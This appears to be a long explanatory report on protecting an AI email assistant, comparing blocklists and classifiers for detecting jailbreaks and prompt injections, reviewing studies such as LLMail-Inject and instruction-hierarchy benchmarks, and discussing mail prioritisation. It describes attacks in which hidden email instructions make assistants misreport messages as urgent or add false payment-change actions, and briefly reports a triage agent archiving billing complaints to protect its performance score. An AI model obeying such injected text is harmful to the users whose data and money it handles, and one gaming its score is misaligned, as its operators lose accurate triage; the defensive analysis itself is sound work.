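| Known method, new goal | Often misses it, because the text is now about something else | Usually catches it, if the attacks in training had varied goals |
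| New method | Misses it, unless its subject happens to bring it close to an entry | Uncertain, because it may share little with the attacks in training |
| Harmless lookalike | A hash lets it through; an embedding may flag it, because the subject is the same | May flag it, because the request is worded like an attack |

A blocklist is most reliable on exact repeats, because a stored hash keeps matching the same message until someone deletes it. A classifier can give a low score to an unusual attack it trained on, because training reduces the average loss over all the examples. Retraining can also lower the score of an attack that the previous version caught.

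A paraphrase that falls outside the entry's threshold usually gets past the list. The classifier can still use anything the new wording has in common with thousands of other attacks.

An attack with a new goal is harder for the list to catch. The false notice about phone numbers may be less similar to the stored attack than the accountant's honest email is, because the stored attack and the accountant's email both mention invoices. If so, a threshold loose enough to catch the notice would also block the accountant's email. A keyword rule for phrases in the false notice would work better, as long as the attacker keeps those phrases. A classifier trained on false notices with many different goals can learn to detect the notice itself. But if every false notice in its training data was about invoices, it may have learned to detect mentions of invoices instead.

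Test collections can hide this problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors that use a model's internal activations, draws on twelve public families of jailbreaks. The researchers note that the prompts in one family share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the string of noise at the end, so a detector could do well on them by recognising that request. They therefore built 850 prompts that each combine a different request with the family's template and one of its strings, and also tested the requests without the strings. A detector that flags a request just as often in both versions is responding to the goal and not to the method. The researchers did not optimise the strings again for the new requests, so some of the 850 prompts may not work as jailbreaks.

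*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents FrameShield, which also uses a model's activations, to detect jailbreaks that conceal what they are asking for. The researchers tested it on goals absent from its calibration data, and the gap in performance between familiar and new goals was relatively small for most of the models.

The invented policy is hard for both kinds of filter to catch because it contains none of the phrases in the stored attack and gives no order that a classifier could recognise. The list might still match it by luck because it is about invoices, but the same match would also catch a genuine policy announcement.

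Both filters may also flag the accountant's messages. The firm can correct the list by narrowing one entry. Correcting the classifier would require raising the threshold for every message, retraining it, or giving it information about the sender.

### A test on unseen types of jailbreak

The most uncertain cell in the table is how a classifier handles a new method. Researchers can imitate a new method by leaving one type of jailbreak out of the training data, as Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. Most of their data came from a collection of 1,405 jailbreaks and 13,735 other prompts, and another source supplied 78 jailbreaks. They used only English prompts and excluded jailbreaks made of seemingly random characters. To add variety, they translated prompts into Spanish and back, then replaced some words with synonyms.

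The test had four steps:

1. Label some of the jailbreaks by type, such as role play or an appeal to ethics.
2. Train a model to recognise each type, and use it to label the remaining jailbreaks.
3. Remove every jailbreak of one type, and train a classifier to distinguish the other jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.
4. Test the classifier on the type left out, then repeat the process with another type.

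The classifier was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a text encoder with 110 million parameters. Only five types had enough examples for the test. For comparison, Hawkins and colleagues also trained and tested the classifier on random splits of the data, in which the same types appeared in both the training and test sets.

| Jailbreaks in the test | Prompts labelled before step 2 | Detection rate | AUC |
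|---|---|---|---|
| Known types, average of 30 runs | – | 98.3% | 0.997 |
| Role play, left out of training | 112 | 96% | 0.99 |
| Posing as a superior model, left out | 38 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Claiming a privileged mode, left out | 22 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Simulating a jailbreak, left out | 34 | 96% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal, left out | 10 | 92% | 0.99 |

The classifier caught at least 92% of each type it had not trained on. A list of hashes could not do this. An embedding list might catch a few, but Hawkins and colleagues did not test one.

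However, three of the five jailbreak types weren't very new to the classifier. Posing as a superior model, claiming a privileged mode and simulating a jailbreak all belong to a group the paper calls privilege escalation, and the paper gives two of them the same description. When the researchers left one of the three out of the training data, the other two remained, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that this helped. Ethical appeals differ most from the other types, and the classifier missed 8% of them. The researchers conclude that the classifier is less likely to detect a jailbreak the more distinct its strategy is. That is plausible, but it rests mostly on one type. The results table doesn't give the number of prompts in each test, so 8% could mean one miss in 12.

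The labels are another weakness. A model assigned most of them, and Hawkins and colleagues report only that it was more than 80% accurate for every type. This gives little assurance for a rare type, because a model that never used the label "ethical appeal" would still be right about that label for more than 90% of the jailbreaks labelled before step 2. Some ethical appeals may therefore have stayed in the training data under another label, which would make the test too easy.

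The scores on known types may also be too high. Every count of labelled prompts in the paper is an even number, which suggests that the counts include an altered copy of each prompt. If so, a random split could put a prompt in the training data and its copy in the test data, and the labelled ethical appeals would come from only five original prompts.

Jailbreaks of different types may also share a vocabulary. "OpenAI", "ethical" and "guidelines" were among the most common keywords in these jailbreaks. On known types, a classifier that used only weighted word counts detected 95.7% of the jailbreaks, not far below BERT. A classifier could therefore recognise a type left out of its training if that type uses the same words, even though its strategy is new. An injection aimed at the firm's invoices would probably contain none of these words.

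*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applied the same design to attempts to make a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. The researchers left out one of four attack families at a time. Their detector, AdvGuard, caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks and raised no false alarms. But all four families had the same goal, so the study only tested new methods of pursuing a familiar goal. Each test set contained about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 30 harmless emails flagged a day in the firm's mailbox.

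False alarms also matter in the BERT test. The classifier was 98.4% accurate on known types, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.6% of ordinary prompts. At the same rates, the firm's filter would flag 98 of the 100 hostile messages each day and about 158 harmless ones, a precision of 38%.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

LLMail-Inject is closer to the firm's situation, because people attacked an email assistant and could adapt to its defences. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports 621 participants in 224 teams, while the later paper by Abdelnabi and colleagues reports 292 teams.

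Contestants played an outside attacker who could email the assistant's user. To succeed, the email had to reach the assistant, get past the defence, and make the assistant take a particular action that the user had not requested. The scenarios differed in how many emails the assistant read at once and where the attacker's email appeared among them. In some, the assistant read that email by default, while in others the attacker had to write an email that the assistant would retrieve. Some attacks also had to extract data from the user's mailbox.

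There were five defence settings:

- Prompt Shields, a commercial text classifier
- TaskTracker, the probe on a model's activations
- a language model acting as judge
- Spotlighting, which marks the text of incoming emails so that the model can tell it apart from instructions
- all four together

Spotlighting changes how the model reads an email but doesn't decide whether to admit the email, so it is not a filter. No setting in the first phase included a blocklist.

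Each setting ran with two models, GPT-4o mini and Phi-3-medium, in four scenarios, making 40 levels. Abdelnabi and colleagues set the detectors to flag no more than 5% of harmless emails. That limit is high for a business mailbox. A firm that tolerated fewer false alarms would need higher thresholds, which would probably let more attacks through than in the contest.

The contestants knew which defences they faced, an advantage that many real attackers lack. But they could not read the assistant's replies. The winner said he would have liked to, since a real attacker could first test emails on their own account.

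| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 370,724 | 90,916 |
| Share that succeeded | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Successful submissions | about 3,000 | about 270 |
| Submissions per success | about 125 | about 330 |

The first phase's 99.2% failure rate includes emails that the assistant never retrieved, emails that a detector flagged, emails whose instructions the model read and ignored, and emails that contained no attack. Only some of these failures show a filter working, so the figure is not a detection rate.

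The success rate per email is also a poor measure of what a persistent attacker can achieve. The two best teams each solved 36 of the 40 levels, and the next two each solved 35. Each defence setting appeared in eight levels, so the top two teams must have beaten every setting at least four times, including the one that combined all the defences. The winning team was a single person. If he had needed 125 emails for each level he solved, his success rate per email would have been 0.8%, but he would still have solved 90% of the levels.

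In March 2025, the organisers began the second phase with the conformal blocklist of successful emails from the first phase. The share of successful submissions fell by more than half. It would be easy to credit the list, but the organisers made several other changes at the same time:

- They cleaned the text of incoming emails.
- They rewrote the judge's instructions.
- They installed the latest version of Prompt Shields.
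- They updated TaskTracker to work with newer language models.
- They changed the assistant's instructions and the user's request to discourage the model from obeying emails.

Any of these changes could have lowered the success rate, and Abdelnabi and colleagues state that the fall can't be attributed to any one of them. The second phase also reused only two of the scenarios. If these were harder than average, the success rate would have fallen even with the old defences. The contestants may have changed too, and the total prize money fell from $10,000 to $6,000.

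Counting the emails that matched the blocklist would not show how much it helped either. Microsoft had announced what the list covered, so contestants had good reason to avoid their old attacks. A blocklist can make attackers give up their best emails without ever matching one. It would then have helped by making them send weaker attacks, but another defence would appear to have stopped those.

The organisers could have measured the list's effect by randomly assigning teams to two otherwise identical versions of the second phase, one with the list and one without. Rerunning the recorded emails with the list switched off would be easier but less informative, because the contestants wrote those emails knowing that the list existed.

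### Published attacks and adaptive attackers

Studies of learned filters can seem to disagree about whether they stop attacks. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six filters using 417 harmful requests from five public collections, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. They disguised the harmful requests with ten published jailbreak methods and tried these on seven language models, though not every method on every model. They ran the filters on both the prompts and the models' answers.

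They concluded that nearly every method they tested can be detected by at least one of the six filters. By contrast, Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors and found that adaptive attackers got past each of them in most cases.

Xin and colleagues tested six filters. OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's LlamaGuard look for harmful content, while InjecGuard and Meta's PromptGuard look for jailbreaks or injections. GradSafe analyses a prompt's gradients, which are the changes that training on the prompt would make to a language model. The last filter is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a judge. The table shows how often each filter flagged a prompt before a model answered. The last two columns are for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

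| Filter | Harmless prompts | Undisguised harmful requests | Requests disguised as a coding task | Requests that a language model reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 77% | 5% | 57% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 96% | 56% | 67% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 100% | 24% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 0% | 75% |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 98% | 89% |

PromptGuard caught almost every attack, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so it could not tell the two apart in this test. Including it makes it easy to meet the standard that "at least one of the six" filters detects an attack. Without it, the conclusion depends heavily on o3. When o3 checked both the prompt and the answer, it let through at most about 9% of the attacks for any method and model, but it also flagged 14% of the harmless prompts.

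The other filters had large gaps. OpenAI's moderation service missed 95% of the requests disguised as coding tasks, presumably because the disguise hid the harmful content. InjecGuard caught all of these but missed about three quarters of the requests that a language model had reworded into more natural prose. Combining filters with different gaps catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. A system that blocked every prompt flagged by at least one filter other than PromptGuard would block between 14% and 43% of these harmless prompts, depending on how much the filters' mistakes overlap.

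These false alarm rates are higher than ordinary email would produce, because each harmless prompt was on the same topic as a harmful one. For example, one harmless prompt asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved in recent decades. A few of the labels are also debatable. Xin and colleagues count a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely as harmless, but a bank might want its filter to flag that request.

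A filter's false alarm rate can vary greatly with the harmless prompts used to test it. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a rate of 0.6% for PromptGuard on its own test set, and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. PromptGuard has had more than one version, which may explain part of the difference between its rates in the two studies. Neither study is a reliable guide to how many of the firm's own emails a filter would block.

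The results of the two studies are compatible because their attackers did different things. Xin and colleagues mostly tested methods designed to overcome a model's own training rather than to evade a separate filter. They also report that a limited budget kept them from making many attempts. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, tailored their attacks to each detector.

The studies also count success differently. Xin and colleagues measure the share of prompts that a filter stops, while studies of adaptive attacks count an attack as successful if any version of it works. The LLMail-Inject contest produced both kinds of figure, as 0.8% of emails succeeded but the best teams solved 90% of the levels.

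The attacks differed in content too. Xin and colleagues started from requests for recognisably harmful material, and a disguise often leaves some trace of the subject. Nasr and colleagues tested their four detectors on prompt injections, which is closer to the situation of the firm's mailbox. Many of the successful injections neither looked harmful nor openly tried to replace the user's instructions, and the detectors could not have caught these without flagging many more harmless messages.

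Neither study shows that classifiers are better than lists. A blocklist can contain published jailbreaks, so a good one might also have caught many of the prompts that Xin and colleagues used. Some of the filters may also have been trained on similar jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker probably needs more attempts to evade a classifier than to evade a hash, but how many more would depend on where the operator sets the threshold.

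### Why nobody knows which catches more

None of the studies reported here compares a blocklist and a classifier on the same live agent traffic at equal false alarm rates. Jaiswal and colleagues tested keyword and embedding filters against the same attacks as other defences, but the set of attacks was fixed. In LLMail-Inject, contestants supplied the attacks, and Abdelnabi and colleagues checked false alarms on 1,000 emails from Enron, an American energy company whose staff emails became public after it collapsed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tests detection on streams of prompts that switch from a known source of jailbreaks to an unseen one. But it replays saved prompts and filter decisions, so its monitor can still observe requests that the filter would have blocked in a live system.

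A list and a classifier have to be compared at equal false alarm rates, because either can catch more attacks by flagging more mail. PromptGuard's perfect scores are an extreme example of this. Exact hashes raise almost no false alarms and have no threshold to lower, so a fair comparison would raise the classifier's threshold until it flags as little harmless mail as the list does. At that setting, a classifier that looks much better at a 5% false alarm rate might catch fewer attacks than the list. An embedding list is easier to compare because the operator can adjust its thresholds too.

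The firm could try this with a month of its own mail, about 300,000 messages, of which 3,000 would be hostile. It could run both filters without blocking anything, set each to flag 0.1% of harmless messages, and have someone read everything that either one flags. The work would be manageable, because the filters would flag about 300 to 600 harmless messages between them. The results would show how many attacks only the list caught and how many only the classifier caught.

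The attacks that both filters miss are much harder to count. Suppose both miss 300 of the 3,000 attacks. Those 300 are spread among almost 300,000 messages that neither filter flagged, so a person who read a random sample of 3,000 of those messages would find about three attacks. The firm could still tell which filter had caught more attacks, but it would have only a rough idea of either one's detection rate. Planting test attacks in the mail would give exact counts, but only for the kinds of attack the firm had thought of.

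Even a well-run trial of this kind would not show how attackers adapt, because they have no reason to change their emails while neither filter blocks anything. To test that, the firm would have to use the list on one group of similar mailboxes and the classifier on another, and let both block messages long enough for attackers to respond. Attackers who write to both groups could use what they learn from one filter against the other, so the firm would need to watch for the same attacks appearing in both groups.

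## Ordering the admitted messages by priority

Once a message passes the filters, the agent has to decide when to deal with it. "Priority" can refer to this order, but it can also refer to whose instructions the agent follows when messages conflict. An agent that confuses the two is easy to exploit, because a stranger's email can be urgent even though the stranger has no authority to instruct the agent.

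| Message to the firm's assistant | Urgent | Sender has authority |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks it to move a meeting that starts in ten minutes | Yes | Yes |
| The user asks it to file last year's newsletters | No | Yes |
| A stranger reports that the firm's order page is down | Yes | No |
| A supplier announces its new catalogue | No | No |

If a stranger reports an outage, an assistant should pass the report to the user before it files any newsletters. If the report also contains an instruction to reset a password, the assistant should not follow that instruction because of the outage.

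### Learning which mail matters to a user

Google launched Priority Inbox, which separates important mail from the rest, for Gmail in 2010. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by its designers Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, defines importance as the probability that the user will act on a message within a set period of days after delivery. Acting on a message includes opening it, replying to it, or correcting the system's label by hand. Mail that the user has had no chance to see does not count. This definition lets the system learn from users' behaviour without asking them to label their mail.

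The system calculates many hundreds of features for each message. They fall into a few groups:

- the user's dealings with the sender, such as the share of the sender's mail that the user reads
- the content, such as a word in the subject line that the user has recently responded to
- the conversation, such as whether the user started it
- the labels that the user's own mail rules attach

People disagree about what is important, but one person's mail provides too little data to train a good model from nothing. Google therefore adds together two sets of weights. The shared weights *g* come from everyone's mail, and the personal weights *w* record only how this user differs from the average. For a message with features *f*,

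*s* = (*f* · *g*) + (*f* · *w*)

Logistic regression then turns *s* into a probability, as in the jailbreak classifiers. Suppose the shared weights give a trade newsletter a score of −1, which alone would mean a 27% chance that the user acts on it. This user reads every issue, so the personal weights add 2.5, raising the total to 1.5 and the chance to 82%.

If the user then ignores the newsletter, the prediction was 0.82 too high, and the program lowers the weights of the newsletter's features. A manual correction changes the weights more than an opened message does, and a new user's weights change faster than an established user's.

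A message counts as important if its score is above the user's own threshold. Aberdeen and colleagues could not find the right threshold from behaviour alone, because many people open mail that is interesting but unimportant, and people differ greatly in how much mail they want marked important. When a user repeatedly corrects labels in the same direction, the system immediately moves that user's threshold.

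The labels matched what users later did about 80% of the time. Aberdeen and colleagues also tested the models on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, largely because the system had mislabelled them. On these difficult messages, the shared model alone was wrong 45% of the time. Adding personal weights reduced the error rate to 38%, and adding personal thresholds as well reduced it to 31%.

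About 2,000 Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) gives a figure of 15% for Gmail users in general. Neither source mentions random assignment, so people who chose the feature may already have read their mail differently.

An agent can't use Gmail's definition unchanged. The firm's assistant opens every message it summarises, so an opened message is no longer a sign that the message matters. The system would have to learn from what the user does next, such as answering the email or moving it down the list.

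### The cost of delay

A user may be very likely to act on a message that isn't urgent. For example, they may read every issue of a trade newsletter, but it can wait until the evening. A message with only a 20% chance of being about a failed delivery may need attention now.

A paper from 1999, which went online in 2013, estimates urgency directly. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, calculate what each message is expected to cost for every hour that it waits:

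1. Sort some of the user's past mail into classes, such as time-critical and routine, and give each class a cost per hour of delay.
2. Train a classifier to estimate the probability that a new message belongs to each class.
3. Multiply each class's cost by its probability, and add the results.

If each hour of delay does 30 units of harm for a time-critical message and 1 unit for a routine one, a message with a 20% chance of being time-critical has an expected harm of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 units per hour.

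The system can use the same figure to decide whether to interrupt the user. Suppose an interruption costs 5. If the user won't check the mailbox for two hours, waiting costs 13.6, so the system should send an alert. If the user will check in half an hour, waiting costs only 3.4, so the message can wait.

Horvitz and colleagues' classifier used the sender's position in the organisation, whether the user had replied to the sender before, future dates, and phrases such as "as soon as possible". One of the researchers scored 200 of his own messages from 1 to 100, and his scores correlated at 0.9 with the system's. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one person's mail, and he had helped to design the system. Microsoft began using the system internally in 1998, according to *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, the company's web page about the project.

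Assuming that every hour of delay does the same harm is a simplification. A message about a three o'clock meeting becomes more urgent as three o'clock approaches, and after the meeting further delay does little additional harm.

### Language models on a real inbox

A language model can estimate urgency without training on the user's mail, but there are few measurements on real correspondence. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) compared eleven systems on 231 emails in Italian and English from one person's inbox, which a personal agent called Foyer was already sorting. Foyer's stored labels for the type of message, such as request or newsletter, were right only 28% of the time, while always choosing the most common type would have been right 57% of the time. The sample was not random, but the labels were clearly poor. Nobody had noticed because there were no other labels to compare them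 with.

Lucca also measured how well the systems judged urgency and whether they ignored emails that needed a reply or a task. The table shows five of the systems. Nimble and Tev1 are decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text.

| System | Urgency correct | Needed emails ignored, of 68 | Unnecessary tasks created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "low" | 69.7% | – | – |
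| Logistic regression on words, trained on this inbox | 73.6% | 12 | 2 |
| Nimble v4-max | 71.4% | 8 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.5% | 5 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.8% | 3 | 19 |
| Tev1 0.8B | 25.1% | 25 | 11 |

Several models did worse at rating urgency than a system that rates every email low. The smallest one, Tev1, rated 217 of the 231 emails as medium or high, when only 70 were.

The logistic regression was the most accurate on urgency, partly because it tended not to create work, but it ignored four times as many needed emails as Gemma 4 26B. Which system is better depends on the penalty for a missed email. Lucca's scoring adds 1 penalty point for each unnecessary task and each piece of junk left in the inbox, and 0.5 for each unnecessary draft reply. The logistic regression has a lower total than Gemma if a missed email adds less than about 6.7 points. If it adds 10, the logistic regression's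 total is 129.5, compared with 99.5 for Gemma.

Much of that gap comes from the logistic regression's threshold for classifying an email as noise. When Lucca set the threshold to suit a penalty of 10, the logistic regression ignored 7 needed emails instead of 12, and its total penalty fell to 109.5. With so few emails, that total is too close to Gemma's to tell the two apart.

Lucca's reference answers are uncertain. One person supplied them after seeing a model's suggestions. When two others labelled 60 of the emails without help, their agreement with him on which ones needed a reply was close to chance. As with Priority Inbox, an operator would have to fit the ranking to each user.

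Messages can be ranked by comparing them with each other, without defining "high" and "low" priority. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) tests this on messages that patients send to their doctors. It compares every pair of messages in an inbox and sorts the messages by their total scores. An inbox of 30 messages requires 435 comparisons, which is manageable. The firm's 10,000 daily messages would require about 50 million, so the method only suits a shortlist.

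The operator also has to be careful about what it rewards. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes a case in which a triage agent was told in its instructions that messages about billing complaints would count against its performance score. The agent archived four such messages that it should have forwarded or flagged as urgent. A single case doesn't show how common this is, but it is a good reason not to judge a triage agent by how little mail it passes on.

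Some evaluations test the simpler skill of carrying out a sorting rule, rather than judging which emails are important. *EmailBench* (2026) includes a task in which the user asks an agent to create three folders and move all high-importance emails into one called "Action Required".

### Turning scores into a queue

Handling the message with the highest delay penalty per minute first can raise the total penalty, because a long task at the front keeps every other message waiting. Suppose message A adds 10 to the total for each minute until the agent finishes handling it, and message B adds 4. A takes 5 minutes to handle and B takes 1. The total is 74 if the agent handles A first and 64 if it handles B first.

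| Order | Cost of A | Cost of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 × 5 = 50 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 74 |
| B, then A | 10 × 6 = 60 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 64 |

Suppose message A takes 5 minutes to handle and message B takes 1, and each minute of delay carries a penalty of 10 points for A and 4 for B. The agent should handle B first, even though A is more urgent. Handling A first would delay B by 5 minutes, for a penalty of 20 points, while handling B first delays A by only 1 minute, for a penalty of 10.

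Operations researchers use Smith's rule to order a queue like this. They divide the harm caused by each unit of delay to a message by the message's handling time, and start with the highest result. A scores 10 / 5 = 2 and B scores 4 / 1 = 4, so B goes first. Moving a message ahead of a neighbour with a higher score would increase the total harm from waiting, so no swap can improve a queue that is already in this order.

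The rule depends on the harm from delay growing steadily with time, so it can fail badly when there is a deadline. An email that is worth 100 if the assistant answers within three minutes, and nothing afterwards, may have to go first whatever its ratio. The agent also has to guess how long each message will take. It could use the average for similar messages, because a request to find a free hour in a calendar usually takes much less time than a question about a long contract.

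### Messages that never reach the front

A low-priority message can wait forever under this rule. If an email has a ratio of 1, and messages with a ratio of 2 keep arriving as fast as the assistant can handle them, the assistant always has a higher-ratio message to handle and never opens the email.

The usual remedy is to raise a message's priority as it gets older:

priority = cost of delay / handling time + *a* × minutes waited

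With *a* = 0.05, the email gains one point every 20 minutes. A message with a ratio of 2 that arrives 10 minutes after the email can still go ahead of it. One that arrives 30 minutes after the email can't, because the email's priority has by then risen by 1.5 points to 2.5. Both priorities then rise at the same rate, so the later message stays behind the email.

In general, if no message can have a ratio above *R*, only messages that arrive within (*R* − *r*) / *a* minutes of one with a ratio of *r* can overtake it. The operator has to cap the ratios, because otherwise a few messages with enormous scores could still delay the email indefinitely. A high value of *a* makes the queue close to first come, first served, and a low value keeps it closer to ordering by ratio alone.

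If messages arrive faster than the assistant can handle them, ageing only changes whose messages are delayed. An assistant that needs 10 seconds per message can handle 8,640 a day, so if 10,000 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 1,360 a day. The firm could run a second copy of the assistant, but this would not speed up tasks that need a person's approval.

Because the ratio divides by handling time, it favours short messages, so someone could delay everyone else's mail by sending hundreds of brief, urgent-sounding emails. The rate limits used against spam also help prevent this.

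### Whose instructions prevail

None of these scores affects who may tell the agent what to do. Developers handle that with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text that a model receives:

1. System messages, which set the basic rules
2. Developer messages, from whoever builds the product (many products combine these with system messages)
3. The user's requests
4. Tool content, which includes emails and web pages

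If the firm's system message forbids sending invoices to outsiders without approval, the assistant should refuse a user who asks it to send one without approval. The same request in an email has even lower priority than the user's.

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises the usual rule that the model should follow lower-priority input only when it doesn't conflict with higher-priority instructions. This rule is too weak for email. If the user has asked for a summary of the morning's mail and nobody has mentioned invoices, an email asking for them doesn't conflict with any instruction, so the rule would let the assistant send them. The firm needs the stricter rule in Anthropic's guidance for Claude, which treats instructions in an email only as information. The user can still delegate some authority, for example by asking the assistant to accept any delivery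 time a supplier proposes.

Models learn the hierarchy from examples of conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers first did this in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and three levels. The basic procedure is:

1. Generate conversations in which a lower-priority instruction contradicts a higher-priority one, such as an email that tells the model to reply in French when the user asked for English.
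2. Fine-tune the model on answers that follow the higher-priority instruction.
3. Use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers of its own, to strengthen the behaviour.

The training data also needs harmless requests at every level, or the model could learn to ignore users and tools altogether. The 2026 paper extends the hierarchy to five levels and treats violations of the highest level as the most serious.

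Four or five priority levels may not be enough for an agent that works with many people and programs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes giving each instruction a number and telling the model to obey the higher number when instructions conflict. The software around the model can set the number from the instruction's source, regardless of any priority stated in the text. Because the numbers reach the model as tags in its input text, the agent's operator would have to remove imitation tags from incoming emails. Otherwise, an attacker could give his own instructions a high number.

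### How reliably models follow the hierarchy

How well the hierarchy works depends on the model's training. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions and ran each test five times. In some tests, a user challenged a rule in the system message. In others, an instruction in tool content interfered with the user's task. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems.

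| Model | Upheld the system's rule against the user | Upheld the user's task against tool content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Grok's results show that a model can be strict with its own user and still follow instructions from strangers, so an operator should check the right-hand column before giving a model access to email.

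The models resisted some kinds of injected instruction better than others. They resisted 94% of attempts to make them close other customers' support tickets and 87% of attempts to extract details from another ticket, but only 45% of attempts to make them misreport the tool content that contained the instruction. An instruction to describe an ordinary email as urgent is of this last kind, because it changes the summary and doesn't require any forbidden action.

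A warning in the system message helps some models. The average resistance to tool content was 63.4% without a warning, 69.3% with a short statement that tool output is untrusted, and 76.2% with a detailed warning about prompt injection. Grok improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Qwen stayed at about 5%.

Claude's perfect score, like any result on fixed attacks, may not hold against attackers who adapt. McCauley and colleagues built the injections from templates and presented them in four ways, but didn't rewrite the ones that failed. In some tests a refusal could also count as a pass, so a high score doesn't always mean the model finished the user's task.

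### Faked urgency

Attackers have long used false deadlines to make people act before they think. TechTarget's *News brief* describes phishing emails from January 2026 in which attackers posed as LastPass, a password manager, and told customers to back up their passwords within 24 hours. The campaign began on an American public holiday, when fewer security staff are at work.

An assistant that ranks mail gives attackers another target. Infosecurity Magazine reports on research that Barracuda published on October 7, 2026, about emails designed to deceive both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. One email carried a password-protected attachment for the person to open and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the instructions could make the assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary. In another example, an invoice contained hidden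 instructions for the assistant to add a false priority action that changed a supplier's payment details.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article gives no figure for how often assistants obeyed. The 45% average in McCauley and colleagues' tests suggests that many models would be vulnerable, though those tests used different attacks.

A system that ignores hidden instructions can still be fooled by visible words such as "urgent" if it gives them much weight. Suppose 5% of the firm's mail is truly urgent, and the word appears in 40% of urgent messages and 5% of the others. A message that contains it then has a 30% chance of being urgent. But attackers and salespeople can add the word at no cost. If they do so until it appears in 30% of the other messages, the chance falls to 7%, barely above the 5% for all mail.

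Facts from outside the message are harder to fake. The firm's records can show whether the sender has an open order, and the calendar can show whether the meeting really starts in an hour. Records also outperformed text in Lucca's results. When the inbox contained another labelled email from the same address, copying that email's label for the sender's relationship to the owner, such as client or supplier, was right 98.6% of the time. The best language model at inferring the relationship from the text was right 60% of the time, not far above the 50% achieved by always choosing the most common answer.

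A contact record helps only if the sender's address has passed authentication. In Barracuda's example, the attack message had the same sender and recipient address, so a system that gave top priority to the user's notes to himself might have put it first.

Claims of urgency should still affect a message's priority, because a stranger who reports an outage may be right. The firm could let the text of a stranger's message raise its priority by a limited amount, and by more if the firm's records support the claim. The model that scores urgency should return only a number and have no access to tools, so that an injection could change the message's place in the queue but couldn't add an action to the user's list. An urgent message may deserve an earlier check, but that check should always be as thorough as for any other message.

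Verified facts about the sender can also mislead a ranking. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes a controlled attack that began with one employee's account and ended in the chief executive's. Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* reports that the attacker used an AI assistant to find a pending payment of $247,500, then asked the finance team to change the bank details. The request came from the chief executive's real mailbox and referred to a real transaction, so any sensible ranking would have put it near the top.

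The finance team could have handled the request quickly and still refused to change the details until someone confirmed them by telephone. Confirming them by replying to the email would not have worked, because the attacker had set up a rule that diverted the team's replies away from the chief executive.

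## Updating the filter as attacks change

A filter that nobody updates gets worse over time, because attackers drop the messages that fail and copy the ones that work. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) measured this decline, known as drift, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

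The data are partly simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are random draws from 76 texts on a jailbreak-sharing website, weighted by its users' votes at the time. The study is therefore better evidence of how the popularity of published jailbreaks shifted than of what attackers sent.

### The update cycle

Suppose an email gets past the firm's filter and persuades the assistant to forward a customer list. A full update then has seven steps:

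1. Collect misses and complaints. Misses come from user reports and from logs of things the assistant should not have done. Complaints come from people whose harmless messages the filter held back.
2. Label them. A person decides whether each message was an attack and, if so, what kind.
3. Generate variants, both of the attack and of harmless messages on the same subject.
4. Change the filter by adding a list entry, rewriting the judge's prompt or retraining the classifier, and set the threshold again.
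5. Test the new version on the new attack, on old attacks and on recent harmless mail, using only messages kept out of training.
6. Release it to a small share of the traffic.
7. Compare its false alarms with the old version's, and switch back if they exceed a limit set in advance.

The firm can also collect attacks that others have published. *GuardrailAgent* describes a filter that searches for new jailbreak datasets and research papers at an interval the operator chooses, such as weekly, and adds what it finds to its stored examples. This can prepare the filter for an attack before it arrives, but only if somebody has already published it.

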